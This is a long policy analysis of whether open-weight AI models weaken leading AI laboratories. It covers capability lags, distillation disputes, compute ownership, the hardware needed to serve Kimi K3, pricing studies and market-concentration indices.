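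Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows part of a hidden lead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could build complete software exploits on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the five-month gap is close to Epoch's estimate of six to seven months. The gap leaves out the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, which nobody outside Anthropic knows.

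A regulator with the power to demand records could measure the actual lag by asking each leading laboratory when its staff first used a model at a given level of capability, and counting from that date. A legislator or board without such records should treat a published lag as a lower bound on the leader's real advantage.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may partly explain how open developers can catch up within months. A leading laboratory spends a great deal on trial and error to find out how a model can solve, for example, a long programming task. A follower that distils the leader's model can skip much of that search, though it still needs a capable model to start from and compute to train it. It cannot copy answers that the leader's service refuses to give or anything the service hides from customers, such as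 the full reasoning behind an answer.

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled its Claude models. In July Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

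The Decoder thinks the K3 test results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up general and programming skills but learn little about exploits, and K3 was much weaker at exploits than its general scores would suggest. This evidence is suggestive at most, because K3 would show the same gap if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills. The timing also limits the accusation, since Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, long enough to affect the last stages of training but not to explain the whole model.

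Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so copying from it is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.3. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models or done the work itself.

Defenders of distillation can point out that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. RedMonk notes that developers therefore complain of broken terms of service rather than infringement. Defenders could add that closed developers trained their own models on text and code that other people wrote. They could also argue that forbidding customers to learn from a product in order to build a rival helps the companies already in front. Those companies can answer that they paid for the discoveries and the follower did not, and that opening accounts under false names goes beyond learning from a product.

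For premise 3, the legal question matters less than how much of the catching up depends on distillation, which no public measurement has established. Recent efforts to block distillation may provide a test. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, that developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. It suggests the lag could grow to nine months. But Chinese laboratories also lost access to some rented chips at about the same time, so a longer lag would not show which change caused it.

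### If leaders stop selling their best models

Followers can distil a closed model only if its developer lets people use it. If the leading laboratories kept their best models to themselves, open developers would lose that source of training data. They could still do their own research and read what others publish, but they would probably improve more slowly.

The published lag might shrink at the same time. Suppose the leaders sell nothing new after January but keep improving their models in private. If an open model matches the best closed model on sale by June, published charts will show that open models have caught up, even though the leaders' private models have had five more months of improvement.

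Mythos Preview is the closest real case to leading developers withholding their best models, and an open model followed it within months. It is an imperfect test, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in the same month, and AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in cyber capability for that model too. Open developers therefore had a comparable model to learn from, which they would not have if every leading developer withheld its best model at once.

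## The computing power, staff and data that a release does not share

Even if anyone could download a model as good as the leader's best, the leader would still have more chips to run it and to train the next one. It would also keep its researchers, its records of how customers use its products, and an app that many people already use. Whether others can use a released model to check the leader, as premise 4 claims, depends on these advantages as well as on how far open models lag behind. Hardware is the easiest of these advantages to count for a particular release.

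### The hardware for one copy

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at roughly four bits each, so its weights need about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, a specialised AI chip or "accelerator", has 192 gigabytes of memory. Eight B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, which seems to be enough.

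The eight chips fall just short. K3 stores most of its weights in MXFP4, a format that adds a shared scaling factor to each group of four-bit values. Other parts stay at higher precision, according to SGLang, an open-source project for running models. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the files at about 1,561 gigabytes, 25 more than the chips hold. The chips also need working memory for the text they are processing, which SGLang puts at about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip. A single request at K3's limit of a million tokens therefore takes up about 27 gigabytes on each chip.

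vLLM, another open-source project, makes software that many companies use to serve models. On B200 chips K3 needs at least 16, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), and it barely fits on a machine with eight of the newer B300s, which have more memory. The project's setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, advises using several machines for real traffic. The developer's own recommendation, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, is a cluster of 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them.

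The simple formula therefore gave half the number of B200s that K3 needs. For another release, the size of the published files and the minimum hardware listed by the serving software would give a better estimate. The developer's recommendation is better read as the hardware needed to run the model well.

### How many copies each side can run

Suppose a ministry has 64 chips and a leading laboratory has 400,000. If each copy of K3 runs on 16 chips, the ministry can run 4 copies and the laboratory can run 25,000, which is 6,250 times as many.

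A laboratory with 400,000 chips is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.74 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing power that year went to research and development. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) rates one of Google's newer TPUv7 chips as equal to 2.3 H100s. If that ratio is used, the research and development half equals about 380,000 newer chips.

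The ratio stays the same however many chips each copy uses. If both followed Moonshot's advice and used 64 chips per copy, the ministry could run one copy and the laboratory 6,250. But the number of chips a copy needs determines who can run the model. A university with eight B200s, for example, cannot run K3.

The laboratory would get less than 6,250 times as much done, because thousands of copies working on one problem repeat each other's work, and some steps in research, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, take the same time however many copies there are. If research output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, the laboratory's advantage would shrink to about 79 times. The square root is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to illustrate steeply diminishing returns.

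| Chips | Copies of K3 | Laboratory's advantage in copies | Advantage if output grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | No copy to compare | No copy to compare |
| 64 | 4 | 6,250 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 4 | 2 |
| 400,000 | 25,000 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that everyone has the same chips, uses all of them for this one purpose and runs the same model. In practice a leading laboratory needs many of its chips for customers and training, which reduces its advantage, but it would also run its own better model instead of K3, which increases it. Each "copy" can also answer many people at once, so four copies might serve much of the ministry's staff.

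The anti-monopoly argument is stronger if several independent institutions have at least 100,000 chips, because the leader's advantage in chips would then be small enough for good staff or a better idea to make up. If most of those who download the model have only 64 chips, that counts against the argument.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI compute. Their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter, equal to around five million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling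 may be significant but is unlikely to add the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

Many of these chips serve other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from the cloud companies, while Google rents out much of what it owns. For dominance in research, it is more useful to know how much each developer can use:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
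|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These are Epoch AI's estimates, and the ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose what chips they have. H100 equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, while actual performance depends on the task. Still, no laboratory has far more computing power than the others, which supports the view that competing closed developers limit one another even without open weights.

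OpenAI's compute rose about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Chip counts can be a poor guide to how good a company's models are, though, and Moonshot's K3 is the best evidence of that. Moonshot is one of many Chinese companies that share about 5% of the world's compute, plus whatever they rent or smuggle, yet it built a model only months behind the leaders. A company evidently doesn't need compute on OpenAI's scale to follow the leaders closely, but it may need that much to get ahead.

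### Training the next model

A downloader who wants to build K3's successor needs compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch. The released weights reflect the developer's successful experiments but contain no record of the failed ones, which the next team may have to repeat.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that expensive training gives the leaders no lasting advantage. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, GPT-4 at $60 million to $100 million and GPT-4.5 at about $500 million. But DeepSeek produced R1, which he considers a match for OpenAI's o1, at a reported cost of under $6 million, using methods described in public technical reports. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's and got better results by putting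 more work into the later stages of training.

Grogan is right that methods can substitute for chips. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. But DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, so it is not comparable to a laboratory's whole budget. Efficient methods also don't stay with the company that needs them most, because a laboratory with twenty times the compute can read the same report and apply them on a larger scale.

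His evidence shows why a well-funded company can keep following the leaders, but not that a university or a small state could. His claim that open models have already reached the frontier also conflicts with measured lags of several months.

### Researchers, user data and distribution

Outsiders cannot learn from a model's weights why its developers chose one design over another. They can learn some of this from a technical report, but the rest only when researchers change jobs. Companies compete hard for these researchers. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI. He also promised that Meta's new laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute". Researchers want chips for their experiments, so a leading company's advantage in hardware can also help it attract better staff. The pay offers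 show only how much Meta expected the researchers to add, and outsiders cannot tell how much they did add. A board or regulator should therefore count this advantage for less than the hardware.

User data is harder to assess. Grogan argues that most of the text used in initial training comes from the public internet, and that any real advantage in data comes from what a company learns by deploying its models. Agent Arena, a public leaderboard for AI agents, collects this kind of data. It records when users confirm that a task is finished, praise or complain about the work, or correct the agent, and when the agent's commands fail. Its rating of Kimi K3.1 Pro was based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to IT之家. OpenAI serves around a billion people and could collect far more data of a similar kind, subject to its terms with customers.

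The privacy that makes open models attractive also keeps this data from their developers. When a hospital runs K3 on its own machines, Moonshot does not learn where the model failed. Moonshot can learn from people who use its own app and paid service, but it learns less from customers who run the weights themselves. Closed developers may face the same problem if they offer more privacy. Meta plans a mode for personal agents with conversations that even Meta cannot see, and if many people choose it, Meta will lose some of its advantage.

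Distribution means having a way to reach users. A startup can fine-tune K3 into an excellent tutor, but it still has to persuade schools and parents to try it, while Meta plans to offer free AI to billions of people. Distribution hardly matters for a ministry that wants a model for its own staff. The next section covers how far distribution protects the largest firms' market shares.

### What the leader gains from other people's releases

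A leading laboratory can download K3, study it and run it internally without a special agreement with Moonshot, but Moonshot cannot download Claude or GPT. A release therefore does not reduce what the leader has, and sometimes adds to it.

K3's software shows how quickly this can happen. Moonshot published FlashKDA, a fast program for one part of the model's calculations, and vLLM's developers built it into their own software. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then made it faster on H100 chips. vLLM's developers report that within a day they had tested his improvements on newer hardware and added them to their version. Any closed laboratory could use the result. Zuckerberg writes in his 2026 essay that AI innovations "are quickly copied and absorbed within months", but others can use a method that a closed laboratory keeps secret only after it leaks or they rediscover it.

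The leader probably gains little from the weights themselves, because it already has a better model. A university that had nothing close to K3 gains much more, so a release can narrow the gap even though the leader receives it too. The leader benefits most when a release includes a method it had not thought of. A board that wants to help followers more than the leader could consider withholding the methods, although this would also make it harder for followers to build the next model.

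### The criticism that openness leaves power where it was

In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* that open AI does little to redistribute power. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) reports their claim that even the most open model does not let people participate meaningfully as long as a few firms hold the capacity to train and run such models.

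Since then, open models have improved a great deal, and the five largest owners' share of compute has grown. The critics were right that releasing models would not by itself spread the hardware. But their conclusion is too broad if participation includes keeping patient records private or continuing to use a model after its maker withdraws it, because people can do both with modest hardware. The criticism is strongest against the hope that downloaders will build rivals to the leading laboratories.

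Lee and colleagues, including Widder, ask whether people escape this concentration when they run models on their own machines. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models could run on ordinary computers. Many popular tools for running models at home depend on it. The study covers 7,681 accepted changes to the program over three years, along with company statements and developers' discussions.

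Participation in the program llama.cpp widened, and by March 2026 it worked with 17 kinds of hardware and 104 families of models. But individual contributors' share of the changes fell from about 65% in the early months to about 30% in 2026, as companies and the core team took on more of the work. Nvidia's engineers came to write about half the changes to the program's Vulkan code, which is meant to work equally well on any maker's graphics chips, and one of their additions works only on Nvidia's. Most companies that released models left others to make them run in llama.cpp. Among the 69 model families with at least five changes, the typical owner contributed none of them.

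In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. The company's formats, conversion tools and default settings now shape which models people find and how easily they can run them. Lee and colleagues conclude that local AI "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling".

This is a weaker kind of power than a closed provider has. llama.cpp's licence still lets anyone copy and change it, so a group that dislikes Hugging Face's decisions can start its own version, which it could not do with Claude. Starting a separate version takes skilled people and money, though, and llama.cpp's own team joined a larger company partly to secure long-term support. The counts also measure programming work and don't directly show how many people depend on each part. The study gives a legislator who wants open weights to make people more independent a good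 reason to consider paying for the maintenance of such software as well as protecting the right to publish weights.

### Renting chips, cheaper inference and smaller models

Supporters of open weights can reply that nobody needs to own a data centre. OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders using mostly rented chips, and the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator that wants to test K3 can rent a machine for a week.

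Renting works less well for a challenger that needs hundreds of thousands of chips for years. It may have to rent from Google or Microsoft while competing with their products, and it has to outbid the leaders. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one xAI data centre and all of another, which has chips equal to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch illustrates, but does not forecast, what could happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Regulators can watch the leaders' share, because challengers can still rent if it stays well under half.

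The second reply is that running models keeps getting cheaper. Grogan writes that the cost is approaching zero. K3 is a poor example of this. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that, unlike R1, it "was not priced as a discount substitute". But three months later Moonshot charged a third less for the stronger K3.1 Pro, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. Better software also helps. vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 chips by using a small, free-to-download helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to verify.

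The laboratory benefits from savings like these too. If a new method let everyone run twice as many copies on the same hardware, the ministry would have 8 and the laboratory 50,000, and the ratio would stay at 6,250. Falling costs matter most to people who could not afford even one copy before, but they do not reduce the leader's advantage over its rivals.

Grogan also points out that extra computing time during inference can make up for a smaller model, which he sees as weakening the leaders' advantage in training. But this makes inference compute more valuable, and releasing weights does not share that compute either.

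Small models are the most convincing of the replies if the user's needs are modest. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) tested models on one or two desktop machines. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters took up about 19 gigabytes, which left one machine enough memory for 161 simultaneous requests of 8,704 tokens each. The staff of a law firm or a newspaper could plausibly share such a machine, though the figure measures memory, not speed. The model has about a hundredth of K3's parameters, and Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top score. The newspaper therefore gains a private assistant, but not one that can match a leading laboratory's system.

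### Zuckerberg's case for stronger defenders

Zuckerberg's answer to misuse, that the police and the military will have more compute than criminals, conflicts with the hope that weaker parties can check stronger ones. If a criminal gang has 64 chips and a government has 10,000, the government can run about 156 times as many copies of K3. Its advantage in output is 12.5 times if output grows with the square root of the number of copies. The government would have the same advantage over an opposition party, or a group investigating police corruption, that had 64 chips. If a 12.5-fold advantage is enough to defeat the gang, supporters of the argument need some other reason to think that the party or the investigators can check the government.

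The essay's example of a lawsuit has the same problem. Zuckerberg argues that the courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, and fairer than they are today if everyone had one. But a tenant with one AI lawyer might face a property company running a thousand copies, which search every past case for arguments and prepare a reply to each move the tenant could make. Meta's plan to auction additional compute would not prevent this, because a property company can usually outbid a tenant.

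Zuckerberg has some good answers. In many tasks, extra compute stops helping once the model is good enough. The tenant's lawyer may need to find only one clause that makes the eviction illegal, and a thousand copies of the model working for the landlord cannot remove it from the contract. He also mentions that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch weaknesses after a security incident, which suggests that a company much smaller than Google can defend itself with models it can download. That is one case, and patching known weaknesses is less demanding than finding new ones before an attacker does.

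Citizens also outnumber criminals, so their computers might have more total computing power. They would struggle to run a model like K3 across those computers, because the chips running it need very fast connections, but millions of people could each run a small model. Citizens can also use courts, elections and the press against a government, while a gang cannot. These institutions could explain how the opposition survives with 64 chips when the gang does not. In that case, though, much of the balance of power comes from institutions that existed before the release, and a government that weakens them will keep its advantage in compute.

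As a remedy, Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing power and commit "the significant majority" of it to people's individual goals. If they did, the tenant and the opposition party could use far more computing power than they could buy themselves, but only as the companies' customers.

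## Whether open models have weakened the largest firms in the market

Customers are safer from a powerful AI company if they can switch to another. Premise 2 of the argument is that they would have too few alternatives if developers kept their weights closed, and premise 4 is that released models help them resist the leading company. Economists have studied both claims with data on prices, use and revenue. Open models have created their own market with many competitors and low prices, but it is much less clear that they have taken revenue or pricing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

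### Why a few sellers tend to win

*Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report on open weights, compares AI models with books and television shows, which also cost a lot to make and little to copy. The chapter puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million. That is $100 per customer for a developer with 1 million customers and $1 for one with 100 million. The larger developer can charge less than a smaller rival with an equally good model, or spend the difference on a better model.

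NTIA expected open weights to do little to weaken the largest firms at the frontier, because newcomers would still lack compute and other resources. It expected more competition among companies that build products on top of models. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is, if many firms offered models while a few controlled most of the compute and staff.

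The forecast about products has held up fairly well. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in a yearly report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that startups earned 63% of revenue from AI applications, up from 36% a year earlier. Some of these startups rely on open weights. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its in-house model on Alibaba's Qwen. But Cursor also grew by offering Anthropic's closed models as soon as they launched, so open weights explain only part of its growth.

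### How a free model limits prices

When many companies host the same open model, competition pushes the price close to the cost of running it. Suppose they charge $1 per million tokens. A law firm thinks a closed model's answers are worth $4 more, so the closed developer can charge the firm up to $5 without losing it to the open model. A translation agency that thinks the answers are worth only 50 cents more will switch once the closed model's price passes $1.50.

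A closed developer with two customers, a law firm and an agency, could charge $1.50 and keep both, or charge $5 and keep only the law firm. It could also sell the agency a cheaper model. In a theoretical model from the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?*, the users who value AI least move to the open model, those who value it most stay with the closed one, and the closed developer cuts prices for those in between. A regulator who watches only the price of the flagship model could therefore miss the effect of an open release.

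The limit falls when a better open model narrows the gap that the law firm sees, and rises again with the next closed release. Switching costs also raise it, because a customer that would have to rebuild and retest its software will accept a higher price.

### What happened to prices

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied prices and use on the marketplace OpenRouter and checked many of the results against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. One of the four economists also works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft. Both companies sell access to open and closed models.

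Competition among hosts is strong. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because newcomers offered open models. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost about 90% less than closed ones.

Closed developers rarely changed their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and 0.9% for closed ones. Most closed models kept their launch price while on sale, and Anthropic introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

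This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a cheap open rival forces the leader to cut its prices. But customers did get a better model for the same money, and the price of a given level of performance fell steeply. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of the best performance of 2023 fell about a thousandfold. Mozilla estimates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years (Business Standard, 2026). It attributes much of this to open models, and says the releases of Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek forced other developers to respond in 2024.

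The timing makes it doubtful that open models fully explain the fall in the cost of AI. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the cost of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90% in the 16 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, after most of that fall. Better chips, better software and competition between closed developers must explain a good part of it.

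A regulator could test the argument on a particular release by comparing closed developers' prices before and after it, for their cheaper models as well as their best. Price cuts only for tasks the open model does well would support the argument. If prices fell equally across all tasks, another cause would be more likely. List prices can mislead because large customers negotiate private discounts.

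Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers who objected could look for another company hosting the same weights, which customers of GPT or Claude usually cannot do. Kimi K3 offers less of this protection because its licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

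### How investors reacted

Investors might sell shares in the largest firms when a strong open model comes out if they expect open models to reduce those firms' profits. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. That single fall could have had other causes, so a better test would look at share prices after many releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Its main results are for government bonds, and compare interest rates 15 trading days before each release with rates 15 trading days after. Rates on 30-year US bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones.

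Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but the study cannot show how. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest, or might change expectations of growth or disaster. Open and closed releases might also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

Björkegren's results for share prices bear more directly on dominance, but they are weak. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had lower returns around open releases than around closed ones. When he added the 2025 releases, the difference became slightly positive for Google and Amazon, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in those years, so the study could not measure how investors viewed them. Björkegren, who holds an advisory fellowship at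 Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, does not claim more than these results support.

### Who gets the use and who gets the money

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined OpenRouter's daily records from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Open models handled 20.67% of tokens on average but earned only 4.18% of revenue. They cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as well on the science test GPQA. In one week of September, Anthropic earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models, accounted for $76,000.

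Mozilla's version of this finding is better known. Announcing its first report on open AI in July 2026, Mozilla wrote that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but capture 4% of the revenue. Business Standard traces the one-third figure to tokens on OpenRouter, which handles a small part of the world's AI traffic. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites Mozilla's report but gives open models' share as 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Both numbers match Nagle and Yue's, so the 4% probably comes from their 2025 data and the one-third figure from a different count.

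Pairing a third of tokens with 4% of revenue exaggerates how cheap open models are. Those shares would imply that open models cost about a twelfth as much per token as closed models, while shares of 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue imply about a sixth.

People who worry about concentration also often cite the figure that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together hold 88% of the US enterprise market. It comes from a November 2025 survey by Tully and colleagues of 495 people responsible for AI decisions at US companies. They asked what share of each company's AI work used each model, weighted the answers by company size, and compared the results with published finances. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had only 1%.

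Both figures come from organisations with an interest in the subject. Mozilla campaigns for open AI. Menlo Ventures has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which ranks first in its survey. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) later used the same 88% to argue for open weights. It was written by an employee of Reflection, which signed the July 2026 letter against restricting open weights.

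| Source | What it measures | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 21% |
| Nagle and Yue, May to September 2025 | Revenue on OpenRouter | 4% |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | Always below 30% |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated spending by US enterprises | 11% |
| Mozilla, July 2026 | "Real-world AI usage", from tokens on OpenRouter | About a third |

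These figures can all be right because they cover different customers. OpenRouter attracts startups and programmers who like to try new models. Companies with strict security rules are more likely to buy directly from a closed developer or run an open model on their own machines, and OpenRouter's records include neither kind of use. The ranking of the leading firms also depends on the sample. Among users of Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, OpenAI had 55.3% in September 2025 and Anthropic had 7.3%.

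Open models have since gained ground on OpenRouter. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026, measured in tokens, and seven of the eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. This is good evidence that programmers have real alternatives, but usage figures don't measure how much revenue moved, since a cheap model can process many tokens for little money.

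Open models could have a low share of revenue either because nobody wants them or because competition has pushed their price down to cost. A large share of use with a small share of revenue fits the anti-monopoly argument if closed developers also have to hold their prices down, but there is little evidence that they have to.

### Why customers keep paying more

Nagle and Yue found that many customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that if all of these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70% and customers worldwide would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. Their estimates of the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, depending on how they scaled up the data from OpenRouter, which has just under 1% of the market. Their preferred estimate of $24.8 billion relies on Menlo Ventures'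 figure for the size of that market.

In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), Nagle presents the saving from switching to open models as value that companies are missing. Nagle, one of the two economists who estimated the saving, is also chief economic adviser to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. He lists reasons why customers might stay with closed models, including the cost of switching, trust in a familiar brand, ignorance of newer models, contractual guarantees and unease about Chinese developers. A bank that pays extra for a guarantee it needs is not wasting money, so the true saving could be much smaller.

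Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy closed ones, those users would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. This estimate, which seems small for a technology that is supposed to prevent monopoly, assumes that closed prices would stay the same. It therefore leaves out the main worry, that closed developers would raise prices once the alternative was gone, and nobody has measured that effect.

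Customers are slow to switch models. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of those using several gave one model over 90% of the work. Open models are also harder to deploy. In a survey of developers reported by Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers commonly complained about the cost of hardware, security, maintenance and the difficulty of hosting.

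Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* how slow switching could make a rule backfire. In their mathematical model, an established developer sets its fee and decides how much to disclose, and another company builds a product on the developer's AI model. The company learns how to get good results from that AI model by using it, which gives it a reason to stay when a competing developer arrives later. Disclosure lowers the company's costs immediately but also makes the newcomer's AI model easier to adopt.

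If this learning is strong, the established developer charges a low fee at first, because a company that has got used to its model will keep paying later. If a law requires full openness, switching becomes so easy that the developer no longer expects to keep the company, so it charges a high fee while it can. The company may then invest less in its product, despite the extra information. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if this early loss is greater than the later benefit of easier switching.

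The trap can disappear if the company can apply what it has learned to a different model. A legislator considering a duty to publish weights should therefore ask how much of a customer's work, such as its tests, instructions to the model and connections to other software, would carry over. The result is theoretical and concerns forcing developers to be open, so it doesn't support banning voluntary publication.

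### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

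Menlo's survey gives the three leaders shares of 40%, 27% and 21%, but does not completely divide up the remaining 12%. Assuming twelve other firms hold 1% each, the index is 40² + 27² + 21² + 12 × 1² = 2,782. It would be about 2,770 if many tiny firms shared the remainder and 2,914 if one firm held it all, so the assumption makes little difference.

If twenty hosts of open models take 30% of use, or 1.5% each, and every other firm's share shrinks to 70% of its former size, the old firms' part of the index falls to 2,782 × 0.7² = 1,363. The hosts add 20 × 1.5² = 45, for a total of about 1,408. If the hosts take only 4% of revenue, the index falls to about 2,565. The index therefore drops well below the 1,800 line when measured by use but hardly changes when measured by revenue.

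The result also depends on whether one counts shares by host or by developer. If all twenty hosts sell the same developer's model, counting by developer adds 30² = 900 instead of 45.

| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| US enterprises, Menlo's shares plus twelve firms at 1% | 2,782 |
| The same, after twenty hosts take 30% of use | 1,408 |
| The same 30%, counted as one developer's model | 2,263 |
| The same, after twenty hosts take 4% of revenue | 2,565 |
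| Actual revenue on OpenRouter, one week of September 2025 | About 4,300 |

The last row uses the revenue that Nagle and Yue report for each developer. Anthropic had about 62% of the revenue that week. If there had been no open models, and their revenue had gone to the closed developers in proportion to their shares, the index would have been about 4,580. Open models therefore lowered it by less than 300 points, even though this platform's users probably like open models more than most AI users do.

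Market concentration seems to have risen among US enterprises. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put market shares at 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI, 20% for Google and 9% for Meta's Llama, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,130. By November the index was at least 2,770. Part of the change may be noise, because the earlier survey had only 150 respondents, according to BigDATAwire (2025).

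Customers should care about how easily they can switch suppliers as well as about the concentration index. A firm with 90% of a market may have to keep its prices low if all its customers could switch to an open model within a week, while a firm with 40% may be able to raise its prices if its customers would need a year. Regulators can ask large customers how long switching would take and whether any have done it.

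### Who leads among open models

Downloads measure competition among open models but don't directly measure whether customers are leaving ChatGPT. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the site's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day, and most of their comparisons included only models less than a year old, because automated programs keep downloading old models that nobody uses.

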